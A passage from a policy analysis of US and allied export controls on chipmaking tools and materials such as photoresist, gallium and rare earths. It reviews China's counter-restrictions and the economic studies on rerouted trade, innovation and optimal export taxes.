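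The Senate text treated servicing almost as strictly as sales. Repairs and software updates at the named companies' factories would have needed a licence, with a policy of refusal (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Eastland reports that negotiators have since softened this. Toolmakers would still need American permission to service restricted machines, but the bill would no longer ban servicing outright. The effect of this change would depend on how often the government grants permission.

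As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Congress still has to pass the defence act that will include it, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

The Dutch government wants to stop the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said so on a visit to Beijing in November, and prime minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. The EU has objected too. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, and Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China for a larger share of theirs. Those sales help pay for the research that keeps these companies ahead of Chinese rivals.

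ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's work on competing machines. It might, but Beijing already has a strong reason to replace ASML, and Chinese toolmakers were gaining market share before the bill was written. The bill is more certain to reduce sales than to speed up Chinese research.

Controls on DUV machines would also hurt other industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. Congress can't easily exempt machines meant for these chips, because a machine that prints 28 nm chips for cars may also be able to print Ascend dies by using more passes.

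The Senate version gives negotiators 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, while the House version allows 240 days. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allied companies might not face the new controls until late August 2027. Chinese factories could order machines during those months, much as Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM in December 2024.

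## Controls on materials

A chip factory can run its existing lithography machines for years, but it uses up materials every day. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET study, Khan (2021) suggests that a ban on photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, could make China's advanced factories lose capacity faster than a ban on machines would. But such a ban can only work for materials with few makers, and most electronics materials have many.

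### Specialised and bulk materials

The specialised materials include photoresists, very pure gases, polished silicon wafers and mask blanks, the coated glass plates that mask makers turn into stencils for lithography. A handful of companies lead the market for each material. They are mostly Japanese for photoresists, wafers and mask blanks, and mostly European and American for very pure gases. Engineers have to test a new supplier's product before a factory can switch to it, because a slightly different chemical can ruin a wafer.

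Aluminium, copper and ordinary silicon are bulk materials that producers in many countries sell to builders, carmakers and power companies. All three can be stored for decades. If one country stopped selling copper to China, the PLA's suppliers could buy it elsewhere or divert a small amount from civilian users.

The same element can belong to both groups. Silicon for aluminium alloys is about 99% pure, while silicon for chip wafers must have less than one foreign atom in a billion. The customs code for pure silicon, 2804.61, starts at 99.99%, so it covers silicon for solar panels as well as chips. The six-digit code 8112.92 covers both gallium and germanium, and even the longer American code for gallium doesn't separate crude metal from refined. Customs officers who wanted to stop only the chip-grade product would need a laboratory test or an accurate certificate of purity.

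Processing can also change a material's military value. Aluminium powder tops Alekseev and Lin's military use ranking, but a control on all aluminium would mostly affect civilian products such as window frames and drinks cans.

A material is not always a chokepoint when only a few companies make its pure grade. Chip factories use a gas called dichlorosilane to deposit thin films. The world market is competitive, but Japan leads in the ultrapure grade, according to La Nación's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. In September 2026, China made importers of the Japanese gas pay deposits of up to 99.2%, saying that Japanese companies were dumping it. Beijing is unlikely to have done this if it expected its chip factories to stop without the gas.

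### Photoresist, from Japan to an Ascend chip

A factory coats the wafer with photoresist before printing each layer, then washes part of the coating away so that etching tools can reach the surface underneath. If the PLA buys a server with Ascend chips, the photoresist is at tier 3, behind the accelerator and its logic die.

Japanese companies hold roughly 80% of the world photoresist market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. Three of them make nearly 85% of the resist for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, puts Japan's share of the whole market above 90%, and breaks down how much China can supply for itself:

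| Type of resist | Chips it prints | China's self-supply |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | Power chips, LEDs | Over 20% |
| KrF | 110–180 nm | About 5% |
| ArF | 7–65 nm | Almost none |

A ban on EUV resist alone would achieve little, because SMIC has no EUV machines and needs ArF resist for Ascend dies. Khan expects it to be easy to identify which resists to control, since each type suits one kind of lithography. That is true of EUV resist, but ArF resist also prints the 28 nm chips in cars, so a ban broad enough to stop Ascend production would also stop much of China's ordinary chip production.

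Replacing Japanese resist would take China years. For each new generation of chips, the resist maker and the factory must go through hundreds of rounds of testing. Shanghai Sinyang, a Chinese supplier, began developing photoresist around 2016, and ten years later it sells only some KrF resist, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. It received 11 million yuan (about $1.6 million) in government subsidies for this work in 2025, so a much larger effort might go faster. Another Chinese company, Xuzhou B&C, aims to mass-produce advanced resists within five years, which analysts cited by Tom's Hardware consider optimistic. Photoresist also deteriorates in storage, so Chinese factories couldn't stockpile several years' supply as they did with high-bandwidth memory.

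ArF resist is therefore a chokepoint, but Japan hasn't used it. When foreign media reported in late 2025 that Japan was considering restrictions, the government's chief spokesman said he knew of no such change. Japan has good reason to be cautious because it gets about 70% of its rare earths from China, according to Semafor's *China-Japan feud escalates after Beijing unveils export curbs* (2026), and in January 2026 China blocked exports to Japan of a range of goods with potential military uses.

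### Gallium, from bauxite to a radar

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, which some refineries recover as a by-product. Other companies purify the crude gallium and combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductor wafers. Chips made on these wafers handle high frequencies and high power well, so they are used in radars, radios and power supplies. The H200's dies are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage threatens an army's radars more directly than its AI chips. For an air force buying a fighter, the radar is at tier 1, the radar's chips at tier 2, the wafers at tier 3, refined gallium at tier 4 and crude gallium at tier 5.

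China produces 99% of the world's crude gallium, according to *Gallium*, Schnebele's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS). The world's bauxite contains over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years' production at the current rate, but other countries lack plants to recover it. The United States has produced none since 1987, and Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped between 2013 and 2016. Anyone building a new plant faces the risk that Chinese producers could raise output and push the price down, since China can make 1,600 tonnes a year but makes only about 900.

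China's first controls on gallium took effect in August 2023. Companies have since announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but in 2025 China still supplied almost all crude gallium. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some phones, but Schnebele finds no effective substitute in many defence uses.

Stockpiling gallium would have been cheap for the United States, which consumes about 19 tonnes a year. That amount would have cost $11 million at 2025 import prices. Even at ten times the 2023 price, a year's supply would cost about $70 million, less than the price of one F-35. But building a stockpile is harder once controls begin. China required exporters to commit each shipment to an end use, which made it difficult to rebuild stocks abroad, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

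### China's restrictions and their effects

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, then banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, shortly after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 it extended licensing to seven of the 17 rare earths, which are metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot, and samarium, which is used in another kind of magnet.

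The gallium and germanium prices in the table are from Kitco's *Niche metals test West’s resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), and the November rare-earth prices are from finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The germanium export figures are from Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026), and those for Japan are from Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026).

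| Material | Military uses | Price outside China | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radar and radio chips | 9–10 times the 2023 level | US metal imports more than doubled in 2025 |
| Germanium | Thermal-imaging lenses, satellite solar cells | 9–10 times the 2023 level | China's metal exports fell about 80% between 2023 and 2025 |
| Dysprosium | Heat-resistant magnets for motors | Nearly 22 times the Chinese price | No oxide shipped from China to Japan in 2026 |
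| Terbium | Heat-resistant magnets for motors | About 11 times the Chinese price | No oxide shipped from China to Japan in 2026 |
| Yttrium | Jet engine coatings | About 185 times the Chinese price | Few processors outside China |

Gallium is the oddest case, because American imports rose to 25 tonnes in a year when China banned direct sales for more than ten months. Japan and Russia, the only producers outside China, made about 9 tonnes between them. Much of the rest must have been recycled metal, old stock or Chinese gallium that came through other countries, though some may have arrived after China lifted the ban in November. The ban made gallium more expensive for American buyers, with the average import price rising by about 30%, but it didn't stop them from getting it.

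The germanium shortage is more serious. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers wanted to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canada. Combined imports of the two fell by about a quarter. Russia bought 28% of the germanium that China still exported in the first nine months of the year, more than any other buyer.

Germanium users can partly adapt. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months, partly by switching to other materials. Lenses made of special glass can replace germanium in some thermal cameras, but this requires redesigning the camera. Recyclers also recover germanium from the lenses of retired military equipment, a source that civilian buyers mostly lack.

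The bottleneck in rare earths is processing. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, but it refined 91% and made 94% of the main type of finished magnet, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by finanzen.at. Its monthly shipments of controlled compounds and metals to the United States have fallen by 75%. The chips in a drone contain very little of these metals, but the motors in drones and lithography machines need the magnets.

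American policy accounts for some of the price increase. From 1 January 2027, the Pentagon may not buy the main types of rare-earth magnet if they contain Chinese material, and American buyers have been paying extra ahead of the deadline. The price outside China of neodymium and praseodymium, the most common magnet metals, has fallen below the $110 a kilogram that the Pentagon guarantees to the American producer MP Materials. The shortage is therefore limited to the heavier rare earths, which hardly anyone outside China can separate.

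### The 0.1% rule and its suspension

In October 2025 China announced much broader rare-earth controls, including a rule on foreign-made products. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, the rule covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The American de minimis threshold is far looser, at 25% for most countries. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reports that the rule also forbade licences for military users and covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. This last provision is much like the American foreign direct product rule.

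Even a 0.1% threshold would not have covered every weapon. If the whole $2 price of one of the F-35's Chinese magnets had counted as Chinese content, the rule would have covered a motor or other part worth up to $2,000, but not a radar worth millions or the aircraft itself. It would therefore have affected component makers far more than the companies that assemble weapons.

China would have had trouble checking a motor factory in Germany, but it wouldn't always have needed to, because the factory would need more magnets and China could refuse the next order. Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because China suspended the October controls on 7 November, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce. Two days later it suspended the ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. In return, Washington reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits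 "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

As of 5 December 2026, both suspensions are still in force. The October rare-earth controls could return after 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expire at the same time. The ban on gallium and germanium is suspended until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser points out that China still requires licences and bars exports to American military users. The licence requirements for the seven rare earths also remain. The suspensions have therefore helped civilian buyers more than weapons makers.

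### What happened after China's 2010 quota cuts

China had restricted rare earth exports before. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and that September it reportedly halted shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until China lifted the quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

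Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how foreign manufacturers responded to the cuts. They added rare earths to an American input-output table and used the Leontief inverse to calculate how much each industry needed, directly and through its suppliers. They then scored each industry's exposure to the cuts, giving more weight to elements that are hard to replace, and compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010.

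Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Alfaro and colleagues found no clear effect on such patents or on export growth within China, where rare earths were still plentiful. One Korean company redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet and cited the price rise as the reason in its patent.

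Foreign industry adapted mainly by learning to use less rare earth material, which lowered demand for Chinese supplies. New mines and refineries contributed much less. California's Mountain Pass mine reopened in 2015, closed soon afterward when its owner went bankrupt, and didn't restart until 2018. An Australian company's refinery in Malaysia began production in 2013.

Alfaro and colleagues modeled the cuts as a large Chinese export tax to estimate their overall effect on output. Other countries' output falls by 0.041% to 0.076% if technology is fixed, and by 0.013% to 0.029% if companies can innovate. Both losses are small because rare earths are a tiny part of any economy. But the model assumes China is the only supplier. The patent and export results compare industries with one another, so they don't prove that the cuts left foreign manufacturing better off. The export effect for the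 United States alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

The results are also less reassuring for an army than for a carmaker. A car motor with ordinary ferrite magnets weighs about 30% more, which is a nuisance in a car but could be unacceptable in a missile. The patents took years to appear, but an army that loses its supply of magnets during a war needs a replacement within months.

### When a shortage reaches an army

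High prices alone rarely keep a military from getting the materials it needs. At November's prices, 10 grams of dysprosium oxide cost about $49 in Europe and $2 in China. That difference would matter little to a missile maker, but it could wipe out the profit on a cheap electric motor. So when a control raises prices but leaves some supply, civilian manufacturers stop buying first. Governments can also give weapons makers priority for scarce metals, as they can with chips.

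An army runs short of a material only if it can't buy more at any price, its designers can't do without it and its stocks run out. In Alekseev and Lin's simulation of a US–China conflict, trade policy has twice the effect once stockpiles are exhausted. The Pentagon has some time to prepare. Its 2025 stockpile plan allowed for buying up to 450 tons of neodymium magnets and 60 tons of samarium-cobalt alloy, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026).

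The heavy rare earths come closest to meeting these conditions. China supplies nearly all of them in separated form, weapons need them in motors that run hot, and China refuses exports for military use. But Chinese licensing officials can't trace a magnet through several foreign factories, so magnets may still reach military users unless China also cuts off civilian buyers. In the same simulation, Chinese export policy has more effect than American policy if each country acts alone, but American policy has much more effect if all US allies join in.

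A Japanese ban on ArF resist could fairly quickly do comparable damage to China's AI chip production. But the PLA could keep using every accelerator already in China, and Beijing could reserve its remaining resist for Ascend chips. Factories that make chips for cars and household appliances would probably stop first.

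## How trade and innovation respond to controls

When a control cuts off a buyer, the buyer can look for another seller, get the same product through a third country or learn to make it. Huawei has tried all three, but one company's experience doesn't show how common each response is or how much of it would have happened without the control. Economists measure this by comparing goods or companies that a control covers with similar ones it doesn't cover.

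### Chip and equipment sales to China

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) measures how US controls changed exports to China from the United States and six other suppliers. It uses monthly customs data from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 six-digit codes covering chips, wafers and chip-making equipment. It studies controls that took effect in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, and leaves out rules aimed at single companies such as Huawei.

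For every exporter and product, Bonnet and colleagues compared growth in sales to China with growth in sales elsewhere, then compared controlled products with uncontrolled ones. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the controls with everything else that changed in those years. For example, if Japan's sales of a controlled tool double in China and rise by 25% elsewhere, sales to China have grown by a factor of 1.6 relative to other countries (2 ÷ 1.25). If the same ratio for uncontrolled products is 1.2, the controls account for a rise of about 33% (1.6 ÷ 1.2).

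| Exporter | Equipment to China | Chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no clear change | −21.6% |
| EU | +139% | no clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | no clear change | no clear change |
| All six outside the US | +66.2% | no clear change |

The American and Japanese chip figures are the least certain. If the controls had no effect, chance would produce changes that large 5% to 10% of the time. The American figure is also a poor measure of the effect on AI chips. Nvidia's accelerators are made in Taiwan, so many never appear in US export data, and servers fall under a customs code that isn't among the 32. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that an export tax of about 4% would have cut US chip sales by as much as the controls did. The codes cover many ordinary chips that the rules left alone, which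 helps explain why the equivalent tax is so low for rules that banned the best chips.

The rise in equipment sales is much clearer. The six exporters together sold about $11.45 billion more a year than their average of roughly $17 billion before the controls. Bonnet and colleagues associate the October 2022 controls with a 28% rise and those of November 2023 with a 74.2% rise. They suggest that the later effect was larger partly because the rules were broader, but their description of those rules includes memory controls and Entity List additions that BIS made only in December 2024, after their data end. They also suggest, more convincingly, that Chinese factories expected tighter Dutch and Japanese controls and bought machines while they could.

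The biggest weakness of the estimate is that China was subsidizing new chip factories in the same years. If those subsidies raised demand for the same machines that the United States restricted, the estimate would include some demand that the controls didn't cause. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed demand in each country to vary separately for each broad family of goods, the 66% rise shrank to 37%, which is still too large to be due to chance.

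Taiwan is the exception, which the study attributes to its chip industry's close ties with American companies and the reach of US rules. The six suppliers' exports of the same goods to Russia fell by about 93% for chips and over 99% for equipment, probably because of the sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion. So sales can fall sharply when the main suppliers' governments act together.

### Lost customers and new suppliers

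Customs data show which countries gained sales, but not which companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, followed links between individual suppliers and customers. It found 176 suppliers that were selling to Chinese companies around the time BIS put those companies on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to listed customers.

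The affected suppliers pulled back from China more than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than the comparison companies did. They may have feared that those customers would pass goods on to a listed company, or that BIS would list the customers themselves. They also formed 38% to 41% fewer relationships with new Chinese customers. (The study's text gives 60% to 68%, which doesn't match its coefficients.)

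American suppliers didn't replace the lost business. In the three years after a listing, they had no clear increase in customers in the United States, Europe or allied countries in Asia. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar companies. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% in the 20 trading days after the announcement, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Weaker sales could eventually slow American research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that US chip companies would spend about 24% less on research after a hypothetical complete break with China.

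The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They lost American suppliers, but their total number of suppliers stayed about the same because they formed 49% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than other Chinese companies did. Revenue also rose by 14% to 17% at their existing suppliers in countries allied with the United States.

These results measure only the number of relationships, and a new supplier may sell less or make a worse product. If Huawei replaced TSMC with SMIC, for example, its number of suppliers would stay the same. The data come from company filings, press releases and news reports, so a supplier that quietly kept selling to a listed customer could look as if it had stopped. Crosignani and colleagues also didn't match the Chinese companies by industry, so that comparison is weaker than the American one.

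### Military goods rerouted to Russia

When a third country sells more of a controlled product, it may be making the product itself or reselling one made elsewhere. Closer tracking of Western shipments can stop a reseller, but not a Chinese factory that makes its own version. Russia's trade since 2022 provides the best evidence for distinguishing the two.

In *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) studied 44 customs codes based on the Common High Priority List, covering goods from ball bearings to computer processing units. They sorted 122 countries into sanctioning, Russia-friendly and neutral groups, and compared 2021 with the following two years.

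After the invasion, the chance that a friendly country exported a given military product to Russia rose by about 20 percentage points relative to neutral countries, compared with 12 points for other goods. Sanctioning countries also became about 4 points more likely to sell military goods to the friendly countries. Rerouting through friendly countries would increase both sets of military exports, but the increases could also have separate causes.

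Some countries report re-exports, which are goods they import and send on largely unchanged. Among countries friendly to Russia, only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan had usable figures. Their chance of re-exporting military goods to Russia rose by 13.5 percentage points in 2022, but by less than 2 points in 2023, too little to distinguish from zero. Better enforcement may explain the drop, or traders may have moved to countries that don't report re-exports. The study measures only whether any trade took place, not how much.

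Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, measured the value of trade instead. The embargoes cut EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93%. Across all the goods the EU had sanctioned, Russia-friendly countries offset about half of the EU's reduction in 2022 and nearly all of it in 2023. Ito found only limited evidence that the products those countries bought from the EU were the same ones they sold to Russia, so most of the replacement trade seems to have come from new suppliers. EconPol's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* supports this interpretation. It reports that China supplied 51% of the imports most important to Russia's economy or military industry, compared with 3% from a group of former Soviet states.

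Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, in *Escaping Protectionism*, found that Russia imported substantial amounts of goods from sanctioning countries through intermediary hubs. They used Russian customs records of individual transactions, which are better suited to tracing this trade than national totals. If a German bearing passes through a free port without entering the local market, the host country may record neither an import from Germany nor an export to Russia.

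Trade values also overstate how many chips Russia receives. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, cites research showing that in 2023 Russia paid 2.2 times the 2021 price for Analog Devices chips and 2.6 times for Texas Instruments chips. At 2.6 times the price, the same spending buys 38% as many chips.

### Chinese innovation after the 2007 rule

Developing a domestic substitute for a controlled product takes longer than finding another seller, so economists need an older control to study this process. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the China Military Catch-All Rule of June 2007, which required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China.

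BIS's 2006 draft covered goods under 77 customs codes. After exporters objected, officials reviewed how useful each item was to a military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. They dropped 18 codes and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported a controlled product before 2007 with those that had imported only dropped products, using data up to 2013.

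| Outcome for affected companies | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Related patent applications by domestic suppliers | +361% |

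Unlike chip factories after 2022, the importers didn't turn to Europe and Japan, possibly because BIS was more likely to keep a product on the list after its review if other countries didn't sell it. The dropped goods are therefore an imperfect comparison group. Officials had considered them sensitive enough for the draft, but removed them for reasons that could also affect how much a buyer needed to innovate.

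Some of the percentages make the changes sound larger than they were. About 12% of the importers applied for a patent in a typical year before 2007, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. For every 100 suppliers, the 361% increase was from about two related applications a year to about nine. The suppliers' research spending and total patenting didn't clearly rise, so they may have redirected existing work towards the controlled goods.

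The supplier result is also a problem because Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that had learned to make a controlled product by then would be more likely to have customers for it, and so to appear in the sample, while companies that tried and failed would be missing.

The evidence on importers is stronger, though its strength varies by outcome. When Liu and colleagues matched importers one to one on size, past research and other traits, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer distinguishable from zero. Granted patents rose as well as applications, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation. State support is harder to rule out because Beijing's 2006 science plan made high-end machine tools and large aircraft national priorities, and the controlled goods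 included machine tools and jet engines.

### Demand one tier up the chain

Making a product at home creates demand for the materials and machines needed to make it. In the three-industry economy used earlier to explain input-output tables, replacing $10 of imported chips with domestic ones would take another $2 of materials, as well as machines that the table leaves out. A government that controls only chips would therefore expect buyers to want more chip-making machines. If it then controls the machines too, demand for lenses, valves and other parts should rise.

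The studies are consistent with this, but none tests it directly. Bonnet and colleagues measured how each control affected sales of the goods it covered. In October 2022, Washington restricted chips and machines together, so the later surge in equipment sales could be a response to either restriction.

The controls of June 2020 and August 2022 covered only chips. Without an estimate of their effect on equipment sales, the best clue is that American equipment sales to China didn't clearly fall. China was therefore buying more machines in total, not just replacing American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones. Its equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. A drive to make more chips at home would explain the increase, but so would subsidies or stockpiling.

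Stockpiling can look like a lasting rise in demand. A factory that needs 10 machines a year might order 30 this year because it expects a ban, then none for the next two years. Its purchases triple in the first year, although its total need hasn't changed. In the customs data, the rise in equipment sales became much stronger about eight months after a control took effect, but the data end in August 2024, too early to show any later slump. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall in 2026, which fits stockpiling but could also result from stricter Dutch licensing.

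If factories are stockpiling, governments can limit the damage by introducing controls together and at short notice. If chip production is moving to China, they would also have to restrict the inputs to that production.

Patents are weak evidence that China replaced what it lost. A patent can cover a minor improvement, and it doesn't show that a factory can make the product reliably or that an army can use it. Jet engines were the largest controlled category by import value in the study of the 2007 rule. When China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, 16 years after the rule, its engines came from an American-French joint venture. The affected importers' sales also fell by about 3.4% relative to the comparison group, so their extra research hadn't made up for the lost inputs by 2013.

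The 2007 goods were also very different from advanced AI chips. The 59 codes include machine tools, navigation instruments and telecoms equipment, and are broad enough to cover laptops and headphones, but none is for integrated circuits. A company trying to replace a controlled machine tool in 2008 could still import most of the parts and equipment it needed. A Chinese company trying to replace an H200 also faces controls on memory and chip-making machines, which should slow it down. But it has far more state funding and a much larger home market, so a government can't use the 2007 results to estimate how many years a control on AI chips would delay a Chinese replacement.

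## Choosing how deep controls should go

A government can't control every input to military AI, so it has to decide which ones are worth controlling. American officials faced the same problem with Soviet weapons in the 1970s, and a Pentagon panel advised them to focus less on finished products than on the knowledge and machines needed to make them. Economists have since worked out how large a restriction should be, given who uses a product and how easily those users can replace it.

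### The Bucy Report

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is known as the Bucy Report, after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force behind it. The task force studied how American technology in airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors could reach communist countries.

All four groups of specialists concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, which they described as "the detail of how to do things", mattered most. A country that learns to make jet engines, instead of just buying one, can produce more of them and improve the design, and nobody can take the knowledge back.

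The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Building a complete factory for the buyer came top, along with licences that included a lot of teaching. Ordinary product sales came near the bottom, not far above trade exhibits, because taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it by current methods. The task force wanted officials to concentrate on these exports:

- detailed instructions for designing and making a product;
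- "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line;
- products that come with advanced operating or maintenance know-how.

A machine is a keystone if it is the only specialised one on a production line. Suppose a factory needs ten machines and can buy nine of them in many countries. Refusing to sell it the tenth stops production, while refusing to sell it any of the others achieves little. ASML's lithography machines fit this description well.

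For finished products, the task force recommended considering what a product would let the buyer do more than what the buyer promised to do with it. Some large computers had been sold to communist countries on condition that the seller keep staff on site and report each month on how the customer used the machine. The Defense Science Board objected that this relied on sellers to report their own customers, and that nobody could be sure of detecting misuse. The same objection applies to the conditions on H200 sales to China.

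An accelerator is an awkward case for this approach. Selling one teaches the buyer very little about making it, but the chip is useful in itself, and developers gain skills by working with it. The task force saw the same effect with computers and warned that large installations would train Soviet programmers and technicians who could later do military work.

The task force wanted controls to preserve "lead time", the period in which the United States had a capability that its rivals lacked. It didn't expect them to keep technology from the Soviet Union permanently. It advised refusing exports that would suddenly improve the buyer's abilities, and more readily allowing those that offered small improvements the buyer would soon make for itself. This advice also suited the companies whose executives sat on the task force, because it would have freed many of their product sales from controls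 while protecting their manufacturing methods.

According to *Cold Controls* (2023), Phenomenal World's review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, the two historians credit the report with starting a new approach to regulating technology trade. Congress wrote the report's priorities into the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Pentagon to list militarily critical technologies. That summer the US Navy tried out a scoring method that used questionnaires from 30 participants to assess whether each technology needed control, whether control was possible and how to do it.

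Setting priorities didn't make decisions easy. In March 1979, GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit for Congress, found that the process for deciding what to control was unwieldy and slow. It also found that the other members of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, considered the American position inflexible.

By 1987 a panel of the National Academies was arguing that the West's lead depended on its own continued progress, and that the United States and its allies needed to develop and buy weapons faster. The panel included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA, so the argument didn't come only from exporters. A draft of the study, described in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, said strict controls helped security only in the "shrinking number of cases" where the United States alone had the technology. That limit is also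 a problem for today's equipment controls, since the United States makes less than half of the world's chip-making equipment.

### A formula for an export tax

The Bucy task force set priorities but had no way to weigh the benefit of a control against its cost. Alekseev and Lin derive one by asking what tax a government should put on a good that both a foreign army and foreign civilians buy. The tax makes the good more expensive for the army, but it also raises the price of anything made with it that the home country buys back. Their rule is

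(tax − 1) ÷ tax = (security weight × foreign military centrality − domestic cost) ÷ elasticity

"Tax" means one plus the tax rate, so a 25% tax is 1.25. Foreign military centrality is the share of sales that ends up with the military, and the elasticity is how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Domestic cost is the share of sales that returns to the home country inside its imports. This version leaves out the usual terms-of-trade gain, the profit a dominant supplier can make by charging all foreigners more, whether or not they are a threat.

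In the simplest version of the model, the security weight is the home country's military spending divided by its rival's, because making the rival's military purchases 1% more expensive is worth 1% of the home country's own military budget. If the home country spends $300 billion and the rival spends $100 billion, adding $1 billion to the rival's costs is worth $3 billion to the home country, so the weight is 3. More general versions also account for how much a government values winning a conflict.

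Alekseev and Lin illustrate the rule with American chips sold to China. They suppose that for every $1 of sales, roughly 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents comes back to the United States in electronics. With a weight of 1 and an elasticity of 2, the right-hand side is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 2, or 0.05. The tax is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 1.05, a rate of about 5%.

| Security weight | Elasticity | Right-hand side | Export tax rate |
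|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.45 | about 82% |

If China can easily buy chips elsewhere, as in the second row, a tax hardly hurts its army and isn't worth much. The third row gives the same rate as the American tariff on H200s bound for China, although Washington didn't calculate its tariff this way.

How deep controls should go depends heavily on the security weight, which is partly a political judgement. American judgements about China have changed greatly. In 1976 the Bucy task force counted China among the communist states that controls were meant to hold back. In 1983 the Commerce Department moved it to the most liberal control category, alongside Western Europe and Japan. According to Phenomenal World, the value of approved export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion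 in 1985.

The case for an export tax also depends on how the rival responds to higher prices. It is stronger if the rival cuts its military budget and weaker if the rival raises the budget to make up for them.

The formula also gives a rough test for moving a control up the supply chain. If the domestic cost of taxing either an input or the product it goes into is negligible, the formula supports a higher tax on the input only if the greater difficulty of replacing it more than offsets its lower military share. For example, if the input's military share is half the product's, its elasticity must be less than half the product's.

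### When a ban is the second-best choice

Governments often can't use such a tax. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the charge on H200s had to be a tariff on imports. Alekseev and Lin treat a ban as the second-best choice after the tax. A government that can only allow a sale freely or forbid it should forbid it if the ideal tax would be high enough.

Suppose a ban on $100 million of chip sales would cost the home country $30 million in lost profit and other harm, and would set back the rival's military by $20 million. With a security weight of 1, the ban leaves the home country $10 million worse off than free sale. With a weight of 5, the setback is worth $100 million to the home country, so the ban leaves it $70 million better off. A high tax could do better than the ban, because the civilian buyers who valued the chips most would keep buying them.

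Even the formula leads to a ban if the weight is high enough. If 20 cents goes to the foreign military, 10 cents comes home and the elasticity is 2, the right-hand side reaches 1 at a weight of 10.5, and no finite tax is high enough.

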